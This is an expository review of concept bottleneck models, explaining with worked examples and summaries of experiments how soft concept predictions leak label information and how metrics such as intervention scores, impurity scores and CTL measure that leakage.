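# Concept leakage and shortcut learning in concept bottleneck models

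## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it supposed to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are properties that people have chosen and named, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. For example, a model that identifies birds might estimate wing colour and bill shape, then use these to predict the species. The design belongs to interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose workings people can follow. It is the standard form of concept-based model, a wider family that bases predictions on representations tied to human-named concepts. The design is meant to ensure that the concepts are the model's reasons, so that people can read them to see what the answer is based on. This can fail when the concept estimates carry information that their names do not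 cover, which researchers call leakage.

The idea goes back at least to 2009, when systems for recognising faces and animals used intermediate attributes of this kind. Networks trained end to end, straight from raw input to answer, soon overtook them in accuracy. The current wave of work began with *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a modern network could make its predictions through named concepts and stay competitive. The field has grown quickly since. Of the works surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

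### Grading a knee x-ray

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a standard scale, using findings such as bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, and hardened bone next to the joint. Koh and colleagues built a model that also grades severity from such findings. Its concept encoder turns the pixels of an x-ray into ten numbers, each of which grades one finding at one place in the joint. Its label head then predicts the severity grade from those ten numbers alone. If $x$ is the x-ray, $g$ the encoder and $f$ the head, the predicted concepts are $\hat{c} = g(x)$ and the predicted label is $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$.

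The encoder is a large image network, as opaque as any other. The head is small, and for the bird task it is a single linear layer with a weight for each pair of concept and species. We can therefore see how the model gets from concepts to a prediction, but not how it gets from pixels to a concept such as "bone spur".

People want this arrangement because a radiologist can read the reasons for a grade, such as whether the model detected a narrowed joint, use them to work out what the model would predict for a slightly different knee, and overwrite any wrong finding. Developers can also tell whether a mistake arose in the encoder or in the head. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using these models for decision support, where an expert makes the final decision, and for automation, where the model handles routine cases and a person checks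 a few concepts in the doubtful ones instead of reviewing the whole case.

There is still little evidence on whether people decide better with such help. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. When telling apart two species of sparrow, people without help were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 79% for those who saw only the model's answer, which was not a statistically significant gain, 82% for those who also saw the concepts, and 83% for those who could change them. With fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, people did about as well overall with the answer alone as with the answer and concepts, though those who saw the concepts but couldn't change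 them resisted more of the model's mistakes. About a third of those who could change a concept never did. Those who did reached 86% accuracy on the sparrows, significantly higher than people who saw only the answer, but they may also have been more motivated.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires examples with both the label $y$ and the true concepts $c$. It also requires two losses, $L_c$ for the concepts and $L_y$ for the label. Each loss is a number that grows as predictions move away from the truth. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

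Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concepts:

$$\min_g L_c(g(x), c) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_f L_y(f(c), y)$$

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and freezes it. The head then learns from the encoder's predictions, errors included:

$$\min_f L_y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y), \quad \text{where } \hat{g} \text{ is the frozen encoder}$$

Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum:

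$$\min_{f,g} \; L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to label accuracy. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box, and as it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Label errors feed back into the encoder only in the joint scheme, so joint training can change the concept predictions if that improves the label prediction.

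### Hard, soft and logit concepts

The knee findings are grades, but most concepts in this literature are yes-or-no properties. For these, the encoder first computes an unbounded score, the logit $\ell$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, converts the logit into a probability, and a threshold at 0.5 converts the probability into 0 or 1. The designer can pass the head either hard concepts, which are the zeros and ones, or soft concepts, which are the probabilities or the logits. Models that pass logits are often called logit models. If two photographs have logits of 0.1 and 4 for "black wing", their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.98, but as hard concepts both are 1, which discards the difference between them.

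Authors often use "hard" and "soft" to describe the training scheme as well. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also require a hard model's parts to be trained independently. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "soft" only for jointly trained models with probabilities. The training scheme and the type of concept value are separate choices, since an independently trained model can pass probabilities to its head at test time.

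### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, and the head then recomputes its prediction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the head is linear and adds 0.5 to the severity for every grade of narrowing on the inner side of the knee. For one x-ray, the encoder predicts grade 0 narrowing and the head predicts a severity of 1.2. A radiologist sees grade 2 narrowing, so she changes the 0 to 2 and leaves the other nine concepts as they were. The head now predicts 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2. The intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so predictions for other x-rays stay the same. It changes only a number inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone altered the knee itself.

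The procedure is more awkward with logits, because a true value of 1 does not correspond to any particular score. Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour.

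A model's intervenability is how much correcting its predicted concepts to their true values improves its label predictions. This partly tests the design, because a head that uses the concepts as intended should predict better with true values.

### The two standard datasets

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of patients who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset holds 36,369 x-rays, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Radiologists graded eighteen findings besides the overall severity. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images and kept ten as concepts: narrowing on each side of the joint, and bone spurs and hardening on each side of both bones. The OAI had assessed most of these findings only in patients who reached a certain severity at some point, so the dataset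 records them as zero for everyone else. Because the concepts could not separate the two lowest severity grades, Koh and colleagues merged those grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each annotation, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. In this version, all images of a species share the same concept labels, even where males and females look different. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind may still carry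 the label "striped breast".

CUB dominates the field all the same. Skirzyński and colleagues found it in 72 of 123 papers published since 2020, and OAI in six.

### What the 2020 experiments found

The table gives the main accuracy results from Koh and colleagues. The knee figures are root mean square errors on the 0-to-3 scale, and the bird figures are the share of wrong predictions.

| Training | Knee severity | Bird species | Bird concepts |
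|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-ray task, where a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. It lowered accuracy on the bird identification task, but joint training recovered most of the loss.

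On the knee task, supplying true values for just two of the ten findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the ranking of the schemes changed and the independent model did best, presumably because its head had been trained on true concepts. In a joint model with $\lambda$ lowered to 0.01, using true concepts made the predictions slightly worse, and the model's concept predictions matched the real findings less closely. On the bird task, the joint model that used logits was more accurate without corrections than one that used probabilities (19.9% error against 22.4%), but corrections helped it less. All these interventions were simulations in which the expert's answer was always the recorded value, and the researchers call the bird results optimistic.

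They also pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misclassified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48%. They attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept, so that a concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. The result is encouraging, but with nearly half the birds misclassified, the joint model was still far from robust to changes in background.

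### Later variants

Much of the later work tries to recover lost accuracy or to avoid the cost of labelling concepts.

Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of a single number. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022), the encoder produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. An intervention sets that probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

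Hybrid models add unlabeled units beside the named concepts to hold whatever the concepts miss. These units are a side channel, a path by which the input can influence the predicted label without going through the named concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examined hybrid models early on.

Post-hoc models start from a trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) find a direction for each concept in the network's internal representation and train a simple head on the resulting scores. If accuracy suffers, they add a residual predictor, which is another side channel.

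Label-free models need no human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to supply the training signal for them. With 4,505 concepts, their model reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, compared with 76% for the standard network.

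### The assumption behind the guarantee

Entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory, make the guarantee precise. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a label $Y$ whose values have probabilities $p$, it is $H(Y) = -\sum p \log_2 p$. The mutual information between the label and a concept $C$, $I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$, is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty on average.

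Suppose there are eight knees, four severe and four mild. If we know nothing else about a knee, the uncertainty about its severity is 1 bit. Four of the knees have a bone spur, and three of those are severe. Of the four without a spur, one is severe. Knowing whether a knee has a spur makes the odds three to one, in favor of severe with a spur and mild without, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The spur therefore provides 0.19 bits of information about severity.

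The conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$, measures how much information the whole x-ray $X$ adds about $Y$ once the concept $C$ is known. If the width of the joint gap, which is visible in the image, determined $Y$ in every case that bone spurs leave uncertain, the x-ray would add the full 0.81 bits, and a model restricted to bone spurs could not use that information.

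Concept bottleneck models are designed on the assumption that this quantity is zero, or close to it. Knab and colleagues state the condition as $y \perp x \mid c$, meaning that the label does not depend on the input once the concepts are given. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$ and describes it as an implicit assumption of most such models. A concept set that satisfies it is called complete. The architecture guarantees only the weaker condition that the *predicted* label depends on the x-ray through the *predicted* concepts alone. Whether the true grade depends on the x-ray only through the ten true findings is determined by arthritis and how radiologists grade it, not by the choice of network.

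## How can a concept prediction carry information that the concept does not contain?

A concept such as "black wing" is either true or false of a bird, so its true value holds at most one bit. The encoder's estimate is usually a number such as 0.83, which can carry much more information. If the exact number varies with the task label, the head can use it to predict that label. Joint training can reward this, but it also happens when the encoder is trained without the task label.

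### A worked example

Let the concept $c$ and another property $z$ be independent fair coin tosses. Both are visible in the image, but only $c$ is in the concept vocabulary, and the label is $z$. A head that receives the true value of $c$ can only guess, and will be right half the time. Now suppose the encoder produces these estimates of $c$:

| Concept $c$ | Label $z$ | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
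| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Every output falls on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the four outputs differ, and a flexible head can learn that 0.95 and 0.25 go with label 1, and 0.75 and 0.05 with label 0. It is then right every time. (A linear head can place only one cut-off on the scale, so it would reach 75% at best.)

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define the amount of leakage as the information that the soft concept $\hat{c}$ adds about the label on top of the true concept:

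$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the whole label leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this task leakage. If the extra information concerns another concept, as it would if $z$ were also in the vocabulary, Espinosa Zarlenga calls it inter-concept leakage.

The losses show why joint training favours such outputs. The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the truth. Its unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The average concept loss in the example is

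$$L_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.75) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.29) \approx 0.17$$

An encoder that output exactly 1 and 0 would have a concept loss of zero, so the leak adds 0.17 nats to the concept loss. Without the leak, the head can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a label loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With the leak, the label loss can fall to zero. Joint training minimises $L_y + \lambda L_c$, so the leak lowers the total when $0.17\lambda < 0.69$, or $\lambda$ is below about 4.

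Increasing $\lambda$ is a weak defence, because the model can leak the same information through a smaller gap between outputs, which adds less to the concept loss. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.97 for "present" and 0.03 and 0.01 for "absent" distinguish the same four cases and add only 0.02 nats, so leaking still lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 34. The added concept loss approaches zero as the gap shrinks further, but the head then needs a steeper response to tell the values apart, and training may not find one. Passing logits makes that easier, since probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 3.5, which are further apart.

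With several concepts, even a linear head can use a leak of this kind. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. If the encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the head can distinguish the two animals by subtracting one probability from the other.

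A concept intervention removes the leaked information. If someone replaces the predicted $c$ with its true value, whether 0 or 1, the head receives the same number for both labels. Label accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the concept predictions were already on the right side of the threshold. This may be why Koh and colleagues' joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when given the true findings.

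### One knee finding that predicts too much

If a trained model leaks, it should predict the label better than its true concepts allow. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by training models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten findings in the bottleneck. For comparison, they gave a head the radiologists' true grade for that finding. The table shows the root mean square error in predicting severity, with the range across the ten findings in the middle column.

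| Model | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head with true findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one predicted finding, the joint models did far better than the true finding allows, and the best of them did almost as well as the joint model with all ten. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that in these models "there is no concept bottleneck". The predicted findings also lack much of the information in the true ones, since the last column shows that with all ten findings, the true values do much better than any model's predictions.

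Margeloiu and colleagues attribute the result to joint training, which trains the encoder to reduce the label loss. They judged the sequential and independent models to be about as good as the true concept, and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. But their sequential models had a lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by as much as 0.09. The encoders in these models were not trained on the label loss, so joint training cannot be the whole explanation.

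### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei and colleagues showed this more clearly with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to predict parity, whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images, so the true value of both concepts was always 0 and could not help predict parity. They trained the model sequentially, so the parity labels did not influence the encoder. The head still got parity right 69% of the time from the two concept probabilities, where guessing would give 50%.

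A soft concept prediction indicates which side of the decision surface between "yes" and "no" an input falls on, and also how far it is from that surface. In the simplest case, the encoder computes a logit $\ell = w \cdot x + b$, and the surface is where $\ell = 0$. The input's signed distance from the surface is $\ell / \lVert w \rVert$. The sigmoid maps logits to values between 0 and 1 but keeps their order, so the prediction still reflects this distance. If the label varies with the distance, the head can use it.

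In the digit experiment, all images lay on the "no" side of both surfaces but at different distances. The score for "is 4" closely tracked an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (correlation −0.72), and the score for "is 5" did much the same. That position alone is enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, reduce the geometry to four clusters of points in a plane. The clusters lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, so it is easy to learn but useless for predicting the label. The soft concept rises with height, so it puts the labels in the same order as in the worked example, although nobody trained the encoder to do so here. A head predicted the label with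 86% accuracy from soft concepts and 50% from hard ones. In a version of the parity experiment without 3s and 4s, the accuracies were 67% and 51%.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, explain the parity result differently. They trained an encoder only on 4s and 5s, then used its two scores to classify the other eight digits with about 64% accuracy. They attribute the result to domain shift, since the model is given kinds of input that were absent from its training, and argue that it should detect and reject such inputs. They add that more concept labels would not help, because the more closely the scores track the features of 4s and 5s, the more information they also carry about other digits with related features. Domain shift describes their own experiment well, but it does not account for Mahinpei and colleagues' version, in which the training and test images contain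 the same eight digits, or for the four clusters.

This kind of leak makes label accuracy a poor guide to whether the concepts matter for the label. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the input had two features and each point belonged to one of three concepts. A head predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts and 95.9% from the encoder's scores, even though the encoder picked the right concept only 87% of the time. A network that used the two features directly reached 99.3%. The encoder had mostly passed the input through with mild distortion. Adding a sigmoid to its output lowered label accuracy to 89.5%, although the relation between concepts and label had not changed. The researchers warn that a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" could be a strong predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease were barely related in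 the data.

### Concepts with no meaning

If soft concepts pass on the layout of the data, they should be useful even when they are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random hyperplanes through the space of digit images and defined each concept by which side of one hyperplane an image falls on. The task was again to predict parity, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft predictions |
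|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A network with access to all the pixels reached 99%, so a hundred meaningless soft concepts preserve most of what the task needs.

Hard values also become more useful as the number of concepts grows. One hard concept places an image on one side of a surface, but ten together can place it in one of up to 1,024 regions, and the head can learn which regions contain mostly even digits. Mahinpei and colleagues take this to mean that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. But if leakage is defined as information that the true values lack, this is not leakage, because these zeros and ones are the true values. The concepts jointly carry information about parity, even though none of them is about parity.

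Hard predictions can leak in the strict sense only through their errors, because a prediction that always matches the concept's true value adds no information to it. Errors are common enough to matter. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model made nearly four concept errors per photograph, and the pattern of errors may differ between species.

For linear models, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how many random concepts are enough. Let a frozen network describe each image by $d$ features, collected in a vector $u$, and let the concept logits be $Wu$, where $W$ is a matrix of random numbers with one row for each of $k$ concepts. Suppose a classifier on the original features computes the score $a \cdot u$. A linear head with weights $b$ computes $b \cdot (Wu) = (W^\top b) \cdot u$, so it matches that classifier exactly if $W^\top b = a$. With at least as many random concepts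 as features, such a $b$ almost surely exists. With fewer, the expected squared error is at most

$$v \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $k = d$. Many image networks produce 2,048 features or fewer, and the label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts. Its head used only a few concepts per class, however, which limits how much of this freedom it could exploit.

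Experiments agree with the theorem. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the learned concept directions in post-hoc models with random ones. The learned directions gave only marginally better label accuracy than the same number of random ones. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck.

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) instead shuffled the concept labels across images, so that each image carried another image's labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a hard model trained this way was right 1% of the time, which is chance. A label-free model with continuous scores still reached 65%, almost as high as with the proper labels. Park had to switch off a filter in the label-free method that would otherwise have removed every concept, so a developer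 following the normal procedure would have noticed the problem. The hard model's result is consistent with the random-surface experiment, because which side of a surface an image falls on depends on its pixels, whereas a shuffled label is unrelated to the image and gives an encoder nothing to learn.

### Why decorrelation is not enough

Concepts can also leak into each other when they are unrelated in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a model on three independent concepts that together determined the label. When examples were ranked by the model's score for one concept, those with a different concept still ranked above those without it about 65% of the time, where 50% is chance.

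Making the units uncorrelated does not always prevent leakage, because correlation measures only linear relationships. In the worked example, suppose the two lower outputs are swapped, so that when $c$ is 0 the encoder gives 0.05 for $z = 1$ and 0.25 for $z = 0$. The average output is then 0.5 for either value of $z$, so the correlation between output and $z$ is zero. The concept loss is unchanged, and the output still determines $z$, which is 1 when the encoder is nearly certain and 0 when it is less certain.

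Mahinpei and colleagues found the same weakness in concept whitening, a method that decorrelates the dimensions of a network's internal representation and rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with named concepts. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and picked a training run that passed the method's own purity tests. A new network trained on any single dimension, aligned or not, could predict "is 1", "is 2" or "is 3" with over 95% accuracy.

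Part of the reason is that each dimension in this model is a grid of activations, which the purity tests reduce to one number. The head's weights were also misleading, since "is 1" had a weight of 0.874 and "is 2" had 0.056, although the two matter equally for the task.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces these results to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing everything needed to predict its concept, which makes it a *sufficient* representation. The usual loss has no term that requires the representation to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing else. If $Z_j$ is the unit for concept $C_j$, training increases $I(Z_j;C_j)$ but does nothing to reduce $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information the unit carries about the input beyond the concept.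 In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

In models that pass probabilities, the concept loss for a perfectly predictable concept is lowest when the outputs are exactly 0 and 1, and such outputs cannot carry any other information. But a sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only at infinite logits, so some variation remains after any real training. Many concepts are also ambiguous in some images, and the best possible probability for those images is between 0 and 1.

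Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept cannot be determined for any point with label 0 but is clear for points with label 1. Soft concepts gave over 99% label accuracy and hard concepts gave 52%, because uncertainty about the concept indicates the label. They regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty that a good model should keep. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, it counts as leakage because the true concept does not contain that information.

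Almudévar and colleagues also measured what the units retain. They used two datasets of computer-generated or staged images in which every factor, such as an object's colour or position, is known. They treated some factors as concepts and withheld others. On both datasets, the standard bottleneck model predicted all the concepts perfectly and got the label right at least 99.9% of the time. A variant that passes only hard concepts got the label right 24% of the time on one dataset and 30% on the other, so most of the standard model's success came from information outside the concepts.

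The bottleneck's units even retained information about factors that had no bearing on the label. Beyond what the concepts revealed, the units removed 7% of the uncertainty about one such factor in the first dataset and 21% in the second, compared with 11% and 43% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore filtered out some irrelevant information, but only as a by-product. Almudévar and colleagues' method adds a penalty for retaining such information.

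## How is leakage measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Concept accuracy, the share of concepts a model predicts correctly, cannot reveal leakage. Computing it means rounding each prediction to 0 or 1, which discards the leaked information. Two models can therefore predict every concept correctly but lose very different amounts of label accuracy when true concepts replace the predicted ones.

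Scoring the probabilities helps only a little. If a model is well calibrated, concepts it rates as 75% likely are present 75% of the time. The four outputs in the worked example above (0.95, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.05) are off by 0.15 on average, which a calibration test would detect. Outputs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01 leak the same information but are off by only 0.02 on average. On the CUB bird photographs, Park measured a calibration error of about 0.024 for both soft and hard models, so a calibration test couldn't distinguish a 0.02 error caused by leakage from ordinary error.

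### Swapping in the true values

The most direct measure is the intervention score, the change in label accuracy when true concepts replace all the predicted ones. With head $f$, true concepts $c$ and predicted concepts $\hat{c}$, it is

$$\Delta = \Pr[f(c) = y] - \Pr[f(\hat{c}) = y]$$

In the worked example, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so $\Delta = -0.5$. The score measures a harm that users would notice, because a radiologist who corrects a finding expects the diagnosis to improve.

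However, an intervention both removes leaked information, which lowers accuracy, and repairs concept errors, which raises it. If each effect changes accuracy by ten points, the score is zero and the leak goes unnoticed. A positive score doesn't rule out leakage either. Koh and colleagues' joint knee model improved when they corrected its concept predictions, yet Margeloiu and colleagues found heavy leakage in joint models trained on a single knee concept.

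Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than leakage. In the experiment shown in the table, Park corrected 143 concepts in random order on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Park also designed the latent-class model, which groups images with similar concept profiles so that correcting one concept also updates the others.

| Model | No corrections | 10 corrections | 50 corrections | Average over the whole curve |
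|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Latent-class | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% | 66.5% |

The label-free model gets steadily worse, as a leaking model would. But its concepts are continuous scores with no natural value for "present" or "absent", so whoever intervenes has to choose a number to replace each score. A poor choice could lower accuracy even if nothing leaked. The other two models also lost accuracy once nearly all 143 concepts had been corrected, although their heads work with zeros and ones. Their heads may have come to rely on patterns in the encoder's errors, or may cope badly with some combinations of true values, and the curve doesn't show which.

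Accuracy can also drop after corrections for reasons unrelated to leakage. Stochastic concept bottleneck models treat the concept logits as correlated random variables, so correcting one concept shifts the rest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their accuracy dropped after the first few corrections. Park attributes this to the update rule, which sets the corrected logit to a fixed value and can shift other concepts in the wrong direction.

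If only some concepts are corrected, the result depends on which ones. After five corrections on the bird photographs, a stochastic model was right 76% of the time when the concepts were chosen at random, and 88% of the time when they were the ones whose predictions were least certain. Correcting every concept avoids this problem but still assumes that the recorded values are true, and in the bird dataset they are often wrong for individual photographs.

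Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish interventions that correct a concept's value from those that edit the input, for example by digitally enhancing the dots on a photographed skin lesion until the model detects them. Editing the input does not test for leakage, because the edited image still passes through the encoder and the head receives whatever else the encoder puts into the concept's value.

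### Recovering one concept from another's unit

Other measures assess the information in the concept predictions but don't test whether the head uses it. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced two scores for "impurity", the excess information that one concept's representation carries about other concepts.

The oracle impurity score starts with a small helper classifier for each pair of concepts, which tries to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the model's output for concept $i$. Its performance $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the probability that it ranks a random example with concept $j$ above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second set of helpers does the same from the true value of concept $i$, which gives $A_{ij}$. This baseline is needed because some concepts go together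 in the world: a bird with a black crown often has a black throat, so even a flawless "black crown" unit would help to predict the throat. For $k$ concepts, the score is

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat{A}_{ij} - A_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Suppose that $z$ in the worked example is also in the vocabulary and has its own unit, which predicts it exactly. A flexible helper can recover $z$ perfectly from the unit for $c$, but scores only 0.5 when given the true value of $c$. The other three entries match their baselines, so the oracle score is $\tfrac{2}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If $z$ is removed from the vocabulary, the score drops to 0 because the unit for the one remaining concept predicts that concept perfectly. The head can still get every label right from a concept that has no bearing on the label. The oracle score therefore does not measure leaked information about anything outside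 the vocabulary, including the label.

Because the score squares the differences, it also counts a shortfall as impurity. A unit that predicts its own concept badly raises the score even if it contains no information about other concepts.

The niche impurity score measures information that is spread over many units. For each concept, it hides the units most correlated with that concept, called its niche, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. The score averages this performance over all concepts and over a range of cut-offs for belonging to the niche. A value of 0.5 means the remaining units are useless for predicting the concept, and 1 means they are sufficient. The score is not compared with a baseline computed from the true concepts, so related concepts can raise it even without leakage.

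### Comparing predicted and true concepts in bits

Parisini and colleagues define two scores, one for the label and one for other concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more the predicted concept reveals about the label than the true one does, as a share of the uncertainty about the label. For a single concept, it is

$$\text{CTL} = \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}$$

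In the worked example, the label is a fair coin toss, so $H(y) = 1$ bit. The true concept is independent of the label, so $I(c;y) = 0$. The four possible outputs determine the label, so $I(\hat{c};y) = 1$ bit. CTL is therefore $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. The oracle impurity score for the same model is 0.

Interconcept leakage occurs when the prediction for one concept carries more information about another than its true value does:

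$$I(\hat{c}_i;c_j) > I(c_i;c_j), \quad i \neq j$$

Like the oracle impurity score, the interconcept leakage score (ICL) allows for concepts that are related in the world, but it measures this excess as information instead of as a classifier's ranking performance.

CTL has a blind spot of its own. Expanding the joint information of $c$ and $\hat{c}$ about the label in two ways shows that

$$I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y) = I(\hat{c};y \mid c) - I(c;y \mid \hat{c})$$

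The first term on the right is leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it. The second term, which is subtracted, is the information about the label that the true concept contains but the predicted concept does not. Concept errors can therefore offset leakage in CTL, much as they do in the intervention score.

Suppose there are four bird species, one for each combination of $c$ and $z$, and the unit named $c$ outputs $z$ instead. The true concept and the unit each carry 1 bit about the species, so CTL is 0, even though the unit's entire bit is leaked information about $z$. Concept accuracy would reveal the fault here, since it is only 50%. A low CTL is therefore most reassuring when the concepts are also accurate.

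Scores computed one unit at a time can miss information that several units carry together. In Havasi and colleagues' animal example, the difference between the probabilities of "fur" and "tail" distinguishes cats from dogs. If both probabilities vary widely between images, neither is much use alone.

Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL strongly predict how a model behaves when its concepts are corrected, and do so better than existing measures. Some agreement is expected for CTL, because it compares how informative predicted and true concepts are about the label, and a full intervention compares how well the head performs with each. The result shows that the estimates track a practical harm, but not that they detect leaks an intervention would miss.

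Hard models provide a simple check on the definitions. Hard predictions can leak only through their errors, so both scores must be zero for a hard model that makes no errors.

### Estimating information from a sample

The formulas assume known probabilities, but researchers must estimate mutual information from a finite set of images, often by sorting the outputs into bins and counting the labels in each. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, the four outputs of the worked example fall into four different bins, and CTL is 1. If the outputs were instead 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01, the first two would share a bin, as would the last two, and CTL would be 0 even though the label leaks just as completely. Converting the outputs to logits doesn't change the true mutual information, but it spreads these values far enough apart that bins one unit wide would detect the leak.

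Very narrow bins create the opposite problem. In the extreme case, each image has its own bin, so each bin contains a single label and any encoder appears to determine the label perfectly.

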